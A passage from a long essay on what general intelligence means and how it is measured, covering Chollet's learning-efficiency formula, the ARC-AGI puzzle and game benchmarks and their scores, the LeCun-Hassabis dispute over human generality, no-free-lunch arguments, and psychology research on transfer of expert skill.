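Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. For one task and one course of training, his formula comes to:

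value × skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

He then averages this over possible courses of training and over all the tasks in the chosen range. Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. The other three terms are defined relative to the shortest program that performs the task at that level. Prior knowledge is the fraction of this program that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, divided by the program's length. Difficulty is the fraction of the program one would still have to write, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

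Suppose two systems learn to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones with 95 per cent accuracy, one from ten examples and the other from a million. Suppose also that the shortest program that performs this well is 1,000 bits long and that both systems start with 200 of those bits, so their prior knowledge is 0.2. The fast learner gets the missing 800 bits from its ten examples, so its experience is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs very little from each example, so the same information keeps counting as new. If each example contains an average of 40 relevant bits that count as new to it, its experience is 1,000,000 × 40 / 1,000 = 40,000.

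If the difficulty is 0.5 for both, and value and skill are left out because they are equal, the fast learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slow learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 40,000), or about 0.0000125, which is 40,000 times less. In practice its score would probably be even lower, because after a million examples little in the task would be new, which reduces the difficulty. A third system with the whole answer built in by its designers would score zero, because it would have nothing left to work out. A test of breadth or level would give all three the same mark.

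Chollet's formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and the value of each task is a matter of judgement. He calls it one useful definition among many. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. This seems right, because a person who could learn any trade in a week but had not yet learned surgery would be a poor choice to perform an operation.

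### Puzzles that should be new to everyone

Chollet designed a test to hold most of the terms in his formula steady, rather than calculating the formula itself. He published the test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that psychologists think people have from birth or soon after, such as basic counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

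The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, gives their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of operations that people had written in advance. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during the test. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 made a breakthrough by reasoning at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. That year's winning entry scored 24 per cent.

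Developers can train models for these tests more easily than the designers had hoped. They can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen a great deal of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that material.

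### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most a few keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. No one explains what the keys do or how to win. The player presses something, watches what changes, guesses the rules and tests the guess. In the game tu93, for example, the player must get through a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers banned letters, numbers and familiar signs such as keys, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set.

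Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished without help. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes.

To score an AI on a level, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it is divided by the number the AI takes, and the ratio is squared. If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. An AI can earn a little extra for beating the human figure, but the ratio is capped at 1.15. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. An AI that matches the human figure on the first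 three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47 per cent.

Actions are a reasonable stand-in for experience, because each one gives the player a little more information about an unfamiliar game. But the squaring heavily penalises unguided exploration, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and a learner with no instructions has to explore. Thinking does not count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

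### From half a per cent to 99.9

Scores rose quickly during 2026. The first figure below comes from the foundation's revised paper from April. Strands Agents, which publishes software for running AI models, cites the Claude Opus 5 figure. The Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
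| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The two results for Astra come from the same model under different conditions. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. OpenAI had argued for such features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with OpenAI's own set-up, while no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it left out companies' special settings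 to keep the comparison fair. It now reports both kinds of result.

Memory seems to explain most of the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it managed at maximum effort in the Standard harness. A person working under the Standard harness's conditions would forget her train of thought after every move and have to rely on her notes. The human testers kept their memories, so the adapter seems the fairer way to compare Astra with people. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. TNW admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

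A harness can also contain a solution that the model did not work out itself. In one of the foundation's trials, researchers built a harness around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with Strands Agents' harness, according to the company. This objection applies less to OpenAI's adapter, because it manages memory in any long task and has no special strategy for these games.

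In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, but on this test they did not. The old objection that AI systems learn only from vast amounts of practice therefore no longer holds for new games of this kind.

### Experience and computing power outside the game

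It still holds for the training that produced Astra. The score covers only what happens after a game begins, and by then a language model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In 2019 Chollet wrote that such a test should not include AI systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude every leading model. His formula is more lenient, since it counts prior knowledge only to the extent that it helps with the task, and the designers worked to make their games unfamiliar. Human players also bring decades of experience. The results are therefore good evidence about how fast the finished system adapts, which an employer would want to know, but poor evidence that its makers have found a way to learn from as little data as a child needs.

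The score also leaves out computing power. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 on a set of 55 games, or about $340 a game. A system that needs fewer actions may still use far more resources, although prices may fall and a fee for someone's time differs from a bill for computing. The foundation's competition partly controls for this by requiring each entry to run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours.

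### Why ARC Prize does not claim AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system had this ability. It kept that position in September, though it called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation. Its reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal that a player can reach.

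Its definition also covers any skill, while these games sample only one family of skills, which people pick up in minutes. Neither harness tests whether a model would remember a game a week later. GPT-5 scored zero on this kind of memory in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Someone learning to run a hospital ward has to build on months of such memories, and often waits weeks to learn whether a decision was right.

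## The dispute over whether human intelligence is general

Most definitions of AGI use humans as the model of general intelligence. Some researchers reply that human intelligence is not general, which would make "general" a misleading word for a machine that matches it. The best-known argument about this was a public one in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind.

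### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun spoke first, saying on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our impression that we are general is an illusion. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they have too little memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

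Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk replied, "Demis is right".

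LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He accepted that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, but said it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason.

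The word "universal" adds to the confusion. Computer scientists call a system universal, or Turing-complete, if it could carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. This is close to what Hassabis meant by "general". By "universal intelligence" he seems to have meant something much stronger, such as doing well in every computable environment, which is what Legg and Hutter's measure rewards. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) interpret him this way and answer that people have neither ability. LeCun is a co-author, and the paper gives the fullest version of his case.

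Goldfeder and his co-authors discuss two reasons for calling people general. An average educated adult can do many kinds of thing, from planning to fine hand movements, and people can train for any given task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. They object that both reasons are circular, because defining generality by what people do makes people general by definition. This is a fair objection to anyone who stops at the definition, but one can also describe a range of tasks without mentioning people, and then check how much of it people, other animals and machines can learn.

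### What evolution prepared people for

Goldfeder and colleagues begin their positive case by arguing that evolution made people good at the skills they needed to survive in the physical world. They cite Moravec's paradox as evidence, the observation that computers do poorly at things people find easy, such as walking, and well at things people find hard, such as chess. If difficulty depended only on the task, the same things would be hard for people and machines.

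LeCun gave a more vivid example in an earlier interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive the same signals. But neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in a scene are usually related, and signals from those points would now reach neurons that are far apart. LeCun is sure that even a person who had the operation in infancy would never learn to see as well as other people.

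Both examples support the view that people learn some things much more easily than others, but they do not show that people can learn only what evolution prepared them for. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people adapt incredibly well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". If this range contains only what our ancestors did, the statement is false, because people also learn to read, fly aircraft and prove theorems. If it contains everything a brain with our evolutionary history can learn, it includes medicine and mathematics, and calling it narrow requires further argument.

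François Chollet and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2017. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists and described human intelligence as specialised in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky replied that people have mastered domains for which evolution never prepared them. Designing rockets did not help our ancestors reproduce, so the abilities that make rockets possible must extend well beyond the problems they evolved to solve. Chimpanzees also evolved by natural selection but cannot do chemistry, so the fact that a mind evolved does not settle how narrow it is.

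People probably build rockets and prove theorems using older skills, such as language, planning and spatial reasoning, and a defender of LeCun could point this out. But a set of skills that people can recombine to do chemistry, law and rocket design is much of what most people mean by a general mind.

### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human chess player ever, so he shows how far people can adapt to the game. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is good only by human standards, because a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult to write. In their view, people in general are bad at chess.

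Engines do beat Carlsen, but calling someone "good at chess" always involves a comparison. Nobody has worked out perfect play, so those engines may also be far from perfect. If losing to a better player made someone bad at chess, every player except the best possible one would be bad.

Stockfish plays chess better than Magnus Carlsen, but that is a difference in level, and generality is mainly about breadth. Stockfish can only play chess, while Carlsen can also hold a conversation and learn a card game from a page of rules. Someone who is moderately good at a thousand things is more general than someone who is excellent at one, even if a specialist could beat them at each of the thousand.

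The example does count against a more ambitious claim, that people can reach a high level at anything if they train for it. People invented chess, have studied it for centuries and reward its best players well, but those players are still far weaker than a chess program on an ordinary computer. There are probably many such tasks, and others that people can barely do. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people can.

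Hassabis's reply that people invented chess does not answer this point, because people can invent a game without playing it very well. His better evidence of breadth is that the same species produced chess, science and the Boeing 747. But no single person could have built a 747. Its designers relied on the mathematics, metallurgy and manufacturing skill of many other people. Hassabis is talking about what people achieve together, with writing and tools, while LeCun is talking about how well one person plays chess.

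### Blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues also try to explain why people would think they were general if they were not. They argue that people cannot perceive their own blind spots and so feel as if they had none. In the interview, LeCun illustrated this with the example of a box of gas. A physicist can describe the gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, but a complete description would include the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the missing information entropy. LeCun suggested that the molecules' motion may have strong structure that our brains are not wired to perceive.

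This is psychologically plausible, since people will hardly notice being unable to do a kind of task they can't imagine. But a mind with very few blind spots would feel general too, so the feeling isn't evidence for either side. The case against human generality has to rest on particular things that people cannot learn.

People have also found many of their blind spots. They built instruments that revealed ultrasound, which they can't hear, and molecules, which they can't see. Even LeCun's example depends on physicists having worked out what they would need to know about a gas. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) notes that computers increasingly let people work with theories too complicated for an unaided mind, and that some apparent limits of the mind may come from training. For example, mathematicians who grow up with category theory, a very abstract way of describing mathematical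 structures, find it intuitive in a way their predecessors did not. People may still have blind spots that no instrument or training will ever reveal, and there is no way to count these.

### Counting all possible functions

LeCun makes his most precise argument by counting possible functions. Suppose a system receives some bits, each 0 or 1, and has to answer yes or no. A function is a rule that gives one answer for every possible input. Two bits can form four inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each can have either answer, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. One gives yes only for 11, and another gives yes whenever the two bits differ.

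With n bits there are 2^n possible inputs, and 2^(2^n) possible functions that answer yes or no to each input. Ten bits give 1,024 inputs and 2^1024 functions, a number with 309 digits. LeCun applied the formula to the optic nerve, treating each of its million fibres as either active or inactive. That gives 2^(2^1,000,000) possible yes-or-no judgements about what the eye sees. He said the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them, and concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

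The size of a system's memory limits how many functions it can learn. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, and the system computes one function in each state, so it can learn at most 2^b functions. A system that can learn every function of ten bits needs at least 1,024 bits of memory, the size of 128 letters of text. Each additional bit of input doubles this minimum. For 50 bits of input, the minimum is about 141 terabytes, and for 300 bits, or about 38 letters of text, it is more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

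LeCun is right that a brain can represent almost none of the possible functions. But the same is true of every finite machine, even a computer that used every atom in the universe as a bit of memory, so the count doesn't show whether a mind is narrow or broad. Suppose two systems each take a 100-bit input, and one has a million bits of memory while the other has a billion times as many. The smaller can specify at most one in 2^(2^100 − 10^6) of the possible functions, and the larger at most one in 2^(2^100 − 10^15). The two exponents have 31 digits each and agree in the first 15. By this measure the systems are almost equally specialised, though the smaller might be a simple controller and the larger might hold everything a person knows.

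The argument also treats all functions as equally important, and almost all of them are useless. A typical function of 300 bits is a list of random answers with no pattern, so the shortest description of it is the list itself. People lose nothing important by being unable to learn it. LeCun said in the interview that people are general about the things they can apprehend, but that a huge world lies beyond those things. If most of that world is noise, we can infer little about human intelligence from its size.

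### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. According to one of them, if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of learning from examples do equally well on average on unseen cases.

A small example shows why. Suppose an island has red, blue and white berries, and each colour is either edible or poisonous. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. A visitor learns about the red and blue berries and has to guess about the white ones. One visitor always guesses that white berries are like red ones, and another always guesses the opposite:

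| Red | Blue | White (not yet seen) | Guess "like red" | Guess "unlike red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible | Edible | Edible | Right | Wrong |
| Edible | Edible | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Edible | Poisonous | Edible | Right | Wrong |
| Edible | Poisonous | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Edible | Edible | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Edible | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Edible | Wrong | Right |
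| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |

Each visitor is right four times out of eight, as anyone using any other strategy would be. Once the visitor knows that red and blue berries are edible, only the first two rows remain possible, and they differ on white berries. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general formula. If a learner has seen the labels of m out of n inputs, and there are k possible labels, then k^(n−m) functions still fit. For any unseen input, each label is correct in exactly k^(n−m−1) of them. With three berries, two labels and two berries seen, this leaves two functions, one for each label of the third berry.

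In a larger example from the same paper, a learner knows that a function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to guess what it does to 0. All inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Most people would guess 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. People guess 0 because they prefer simple rules, a preference that does not come from the examples.

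Experience with earlier problems doesn't justify it either, since those problems might have nothing in common with the next one. Even evolution needs a starting bias. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. Each day brings a number, and only the creatures whose function returns that number unchanged survive. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those numbers correctly. If every possible function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will get through the fourth day. More will survive if simple functions were more common at the start, which is likely in real biology, where molecules can form simple computing machines.

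Goldfeder and colleagues correctly conclude from the no free lunch theorem that a truly general intelligence, one that is best at everything, is impossible. Hassabis conceded this. But the theorem applies equally to people and all other learners, so, like the counting argument, it cannot be used to rank them by breadth. If every problem were equally likely, a human, a chess program and a coin toss would be right equally often on average. A specialist would do no better, because studying past games would not help it with the next one.

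### Problems that share structure

In practice, not all problems are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use compression to explain how real data differs from random data. If all strings of bits are equally likely, at most one in about 524,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so nearly all such data is patternless and nothing can be learned from it. But they compressed the labels of real datasets well below the size that random labels would need, and so could rule out with great confidence that the labels were random.

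A learner that prefers simple patterns may therefore do well on many unrelated problems. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, for example on airline delays and link clicks, into images and gave these to convolutional networks, which engineers had designed for photographs. These networks connect neighbouring points, much as the visual cortex does in LeCun's account, but neighbouring points in these images had no special connection. The networks still learned patterns that held for new examples, and the researchers proved guarantees about how well those patterns would hold.

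This is a rough counterpart of LeCun's scrambled optic nerve. It shows that a system with specialised wiring can still learn many things it was not designed for. This is compatible with LeCun's argument, because he claimed only that vision would be worse, and a network designed for tables might have done better here. The paper also reports that language models prefer simple number sequences even before any training, so part of this preference comes from the models' design.

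These results rebut the claim that no free lunch makes broad learners impossible, but they do not show that people are broad learners. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* points out that, in science, a structured world makes some search strategies better than others, but this is no reason to think that ours is among the best. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it, which is a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure too.

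Breadth may also have a drawback. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy does better by using it on a few tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many. This argument would be decisive if tasks had nothing in common. When they do have something in common, practice at one can improve performance on another, as they acknowledge. But tasks can also compete for the same capacity, which makes performance worse. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and has to be determined by experiment.

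### Whether universality is enough

Another objection to Hassabis's theoretical point is that universality is too easy to achieve. Rule 110, for example, is a set of instructions for changing the colours in a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so eight short instructions describe the whole system. Matthew Cook, a computer scientist, proved that Rule 110 is Turing-complete. With a long enough row and the right starting pattern, it could carry out any computation, but nobody would call it intelligent.

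If time doesn't matter, a very simple program can learn, and not just compute, anything computable, which is the theoretical ability that Hassabis describes. It tries all possible programs, beginning with the shortest, and keeps one that fits the examples so far. At a billion programs per second, it would take about 40 trillion years to go through all those that are 100 bits long. It could not learn to play noughts and crosses in a lifetime, so universality can't be sufficient for general intelligence, though it may be necessary.

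Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar reply about people. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but say it would hardly matter if they were, because with finite memory, time and attention people can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a valid objection to defining intelligence as universality, but it does not show that people are narrow, because it again compares what they can do with everything that is possible.

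The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, who could in principle understand anything that can be explained. He does not regard our limited speed and memory as a fundamental barrier, because we can add to both with computers. This version of universality deals better with Rule 110, since a row of cells does not normally produce explanations. It also fits the history of science, in which people came to understand stars and atoms that had played no part in their evolution.

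Deutsch's claim is hard to test, however. No failure to understand something could refute it, since somebody may understand it later. The claim also leaves out time, as Hassabis's does. A person who needed ten thousand years to understand quantum mechanics would still count as a universal explainer. Deutsch also treats universality as something a mind either has or lacks, so his account can't be used to judge whether one person or machine is more general than another. That comparison depends on what each can learn with the time and memory it has.

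### What is verbal and what is factual

LeCun was right that much of the disagreement is about words. He and Hassabis agree that human beings are finite and partly specialised, that a brain with unlimited time and memory could in theory compute anything computable, and that Carlsen does not play perfect chess. Hassabis calls such a mind general because it can learn so much, while LeCun refuses to because what it can learn is a tiny part of everything possible. No experiment could show which of them is using the word correctly, though Hassabis is closer to ordinary usage, in which a hospital can be called general without treating every conceivable disease.

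Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system general has no definite meaning until one specifies a set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success, and what resources the system may use. On this view, "people are general" is incomplete, like "Oslo is far away". People may be general across the subjects taught in schools but not across all functions of 100 bits. Majumdar also says that humans fail every formal notion of generality, because their competence depends on the tasks they have adapted to. By his own argument, this is true of any system, not just humans.

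Other parts of the dispute are questions of fact, such as how many kinds of task one person can learn to a useful level, how long this takes, and how people compare in this with other animals and with machines. Others are how much of our difficulty with certain tasks comes from the brain's wiring, and how far training or tools can make up for it. If LeCun is right about the visual cortex, people should learn much more slowly when a task lacks the regularities of the physical world.

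ARC-AGI-3 can't test the limits of human generality well, because its designers kept only games that some people could solve. This is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but it removes tasks on which human learning might fail. Researchers would also need tasks that they hadn't chosen for being solvable by people, such as recognising pictures whose pixels have all been scrambled in the same way, and would have to measure how much people improve with practice.

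## How far an expert's skill carries beyond its field

Feigenbaum and his colleagues thought a chess master was unlikely to also be an expert algebraist. Psychologists have tested ideas like this since 1901 by studying transfer, the use in one task of what someone learned in another. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, call transfer near when the two fields are closely related, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far when they are only loosely related, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese. An expert's domain is the field of tasks in which she has trained and performs reliably. If transfer is mostly near, becoming an expert does little to broaden what she can do outside that domain.

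### Guessing areas and marking words

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, trained people on a simple task and tested them on similar tasks before and after. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an e and an s until they were considerably faster. The experiment tested whether this practice also helped people spot other things, such as misspelled words or words of a certain length.

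In another experiment, Woodworth and Thorndike had six people estimate the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. The people got better at judging rectangles, but they generally improved less on other shapes, and some did not improve on those at all. Even rectangles of nearly the same size seemed to call for separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for rectangles of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for those of 42. With about ten guesses at each size, a single difference like this could be luck, but four of the six sets of results the researchers checked had far more such jumps than chance would produce.

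They concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks share "identical elements". Someone who knows what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle with it, and someone who has noticed that she always guesses too low can correct for this with any shape. This theory is hard to refute, because one can explain almost any case of transfer afterwards by finding something the two tasks have in common. To make it useful, psychologists had to say in advance what the elements of a skill were, and they made the most progress with chess.

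### What chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that chess masters consider better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. Masters could also look at a position for five seconds and then set it up again almost perfectly. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. In middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

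The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he remembered familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. On their account, everyone's short-term memory holds only about five items, but an item can be a single piece for a beginner and a group of four or five for a master, so a master's five items cover more than 20 pieces. The timing with which players put pieces on the board fitted this idea. They tended to place several in quick succession and then pause for two seconds or more, and the pieces within a burst were usually connected, such as one defending another.

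The same patterns help in play, because a player's memory links many of them to moves that are likely to be good. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites an estimate that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to learn them. The skill stays in its domain because the patterns are arrangements of chess pieces, which are no help in solving an equation, for example.

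Chase and Simon tested only three people, and their finding that the strongest player had no advantage on scrambled positions was unusual. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with scrambled positions. The strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's. The advantage was small, though. An increase of 400 points in a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of strength in chess, corresponded to about one extra piece recalled from a scrambled position and about five from a real one.

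Chunks can explain this too. A few familiar patterns appear by chance on a scrambled board, and someone who knows more patterns will notice more of them. A computer program that had learned its chunks from real games also remembered scrambled positions better as it learned more. In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) found similar results for other kinds of expert, including musicians who saw shuffled notes and programmers who saw lines of code in the wrong order. The experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that may never have been published.

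All these tests used material from the expert's own field, even when it was scrambled. Gobet and Simon reported that the few studies available by 1996 had found no advantage for chess players outside chess. In one of these studies, from 1927, masters did better than a control group on tests that used chess material but not on other tests.

A chess master's domain may even be smaller than chess. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, players who specialised in certain openings (the first moves of a game) remembered positions and solved problems much better when these came from their own openings. The difference was about one standard deviation in skill, enough to make a grandmaster play like an ordinary master. But an ordinary master is still far better than nearly everyone else. Skill seems to decline gradually as positions become less familiar, so a domain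 has no exact boundary.

### Seventy-nine digits and six consonants

In the late 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson recruited Steve Faloon, a student whom Ericsson describes in *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* (Nautilus) as a typical undergraduate at their university. They read him random digits at one per second and asked him to repeat them in order. At first he could repeat seven, which is about normal. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980).

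*A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) explains how Faloon remembered long strings of digits. He was a good long-distance runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. If a group made no sense as a time, he might treat it as an age, so he remembered 893 as 89.3, the age of a very old man.

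This trick alone could not have got him to 79 digits. If he could hold seven items and each was a group of four digits, his limit would have been 28. He exceeded that limit by deciding beforehand how to arrange the digits, first into groups and then into groups of groups, so that he could recall each one by its place in the plan. Another trainee turned digits into dates and times of day but made no such plan, and never got beyond about 18.

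After Faloon had practiced with digits for three months, the researchers gave him letters instead, and his span fell back to about six consonants. He couldn't use running times to remember letters, and his short-term memory had apparently not grown. Even with digits, he almost never tried to hold more than six in his head without turning them into something else.

This was one session with one person, but it fits the evidence from chess. Other people's skills have also carried over when the material stayed the same. In a later paper, Chase and Ericsson note that experts in mental arithmetic can usually remember two or three times as many digits as other people, although they never tried to improve their digit span. They practice keeping numbers in mind a lot when they calculate.

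Faloon's method was less specialised than the running times he used in it. The researchers taught it to another runner, who after about 75 hours was doing better than Faloon had at the same stage. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people with average memories who learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits, using historical dates or the names of objects. Faloon might also have found a code for letters, and he already knew how to organise his groups. The one session with letters showed only that he could not find a code immediately.

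### From one patient to the next

Even in medicine, where problems are less uniform than chess positions or strings of digits, a doctor's success on one case is a poor guide to success on another. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka reported this finding, now known as case specificity, in 1978. Some researchers in the 1970s had thought that good doctors shared a method of forming and testing hypotheses that they could apply to any patient. *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between performance on different cases. Even at 0.3, performance on one case accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation between people on another.

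The idea of a general skill survived for some time. According to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, Christine McGuire complained in 1985 that examiners were still pursuing this "chimera" despite the many studies against it. She thought doctors who had the right idea within moments of meeting a patient were probably recognizing familiar patterns, much as a chess master does. By 2002 Elstein had himself become a severe critic of the older theory.

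Teaching experiments also suggest that diagnostic skill depends on knowing the particular illness. In *Illness script development in pre-clinical education through case-based clinical reasoning training*, 32 medical students diagnosed illnesses they had practised in class and others they had not. They averaged 1.63 points on the practised illnesses and 1.15 on the others.

Some medical skills vary less with the case. Listening to a chest, for example, is much the same task whatever the patient has. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* looked at students who had failed examinations with actors playing patients. Across three cases, half of the 14 kinds of interviewing problem varied with the case, but none of the problems with physical examination or professional conduct did.

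Over many patients, some doctors will be reliably better than their colleagues, even if the correlation between single cases is low, because one case is a very small sample. If the correlation between any two cases is 0.2, the correlation between a doctor's average score on ten cases and her average on ten others is (10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 0.71. We can't tell from these figures whether the better doctors reason better or just know more illnesses, but a patient with a rare disease has good reason to ask how many such cases the doctor has seen.

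### Experience that does not produce skill

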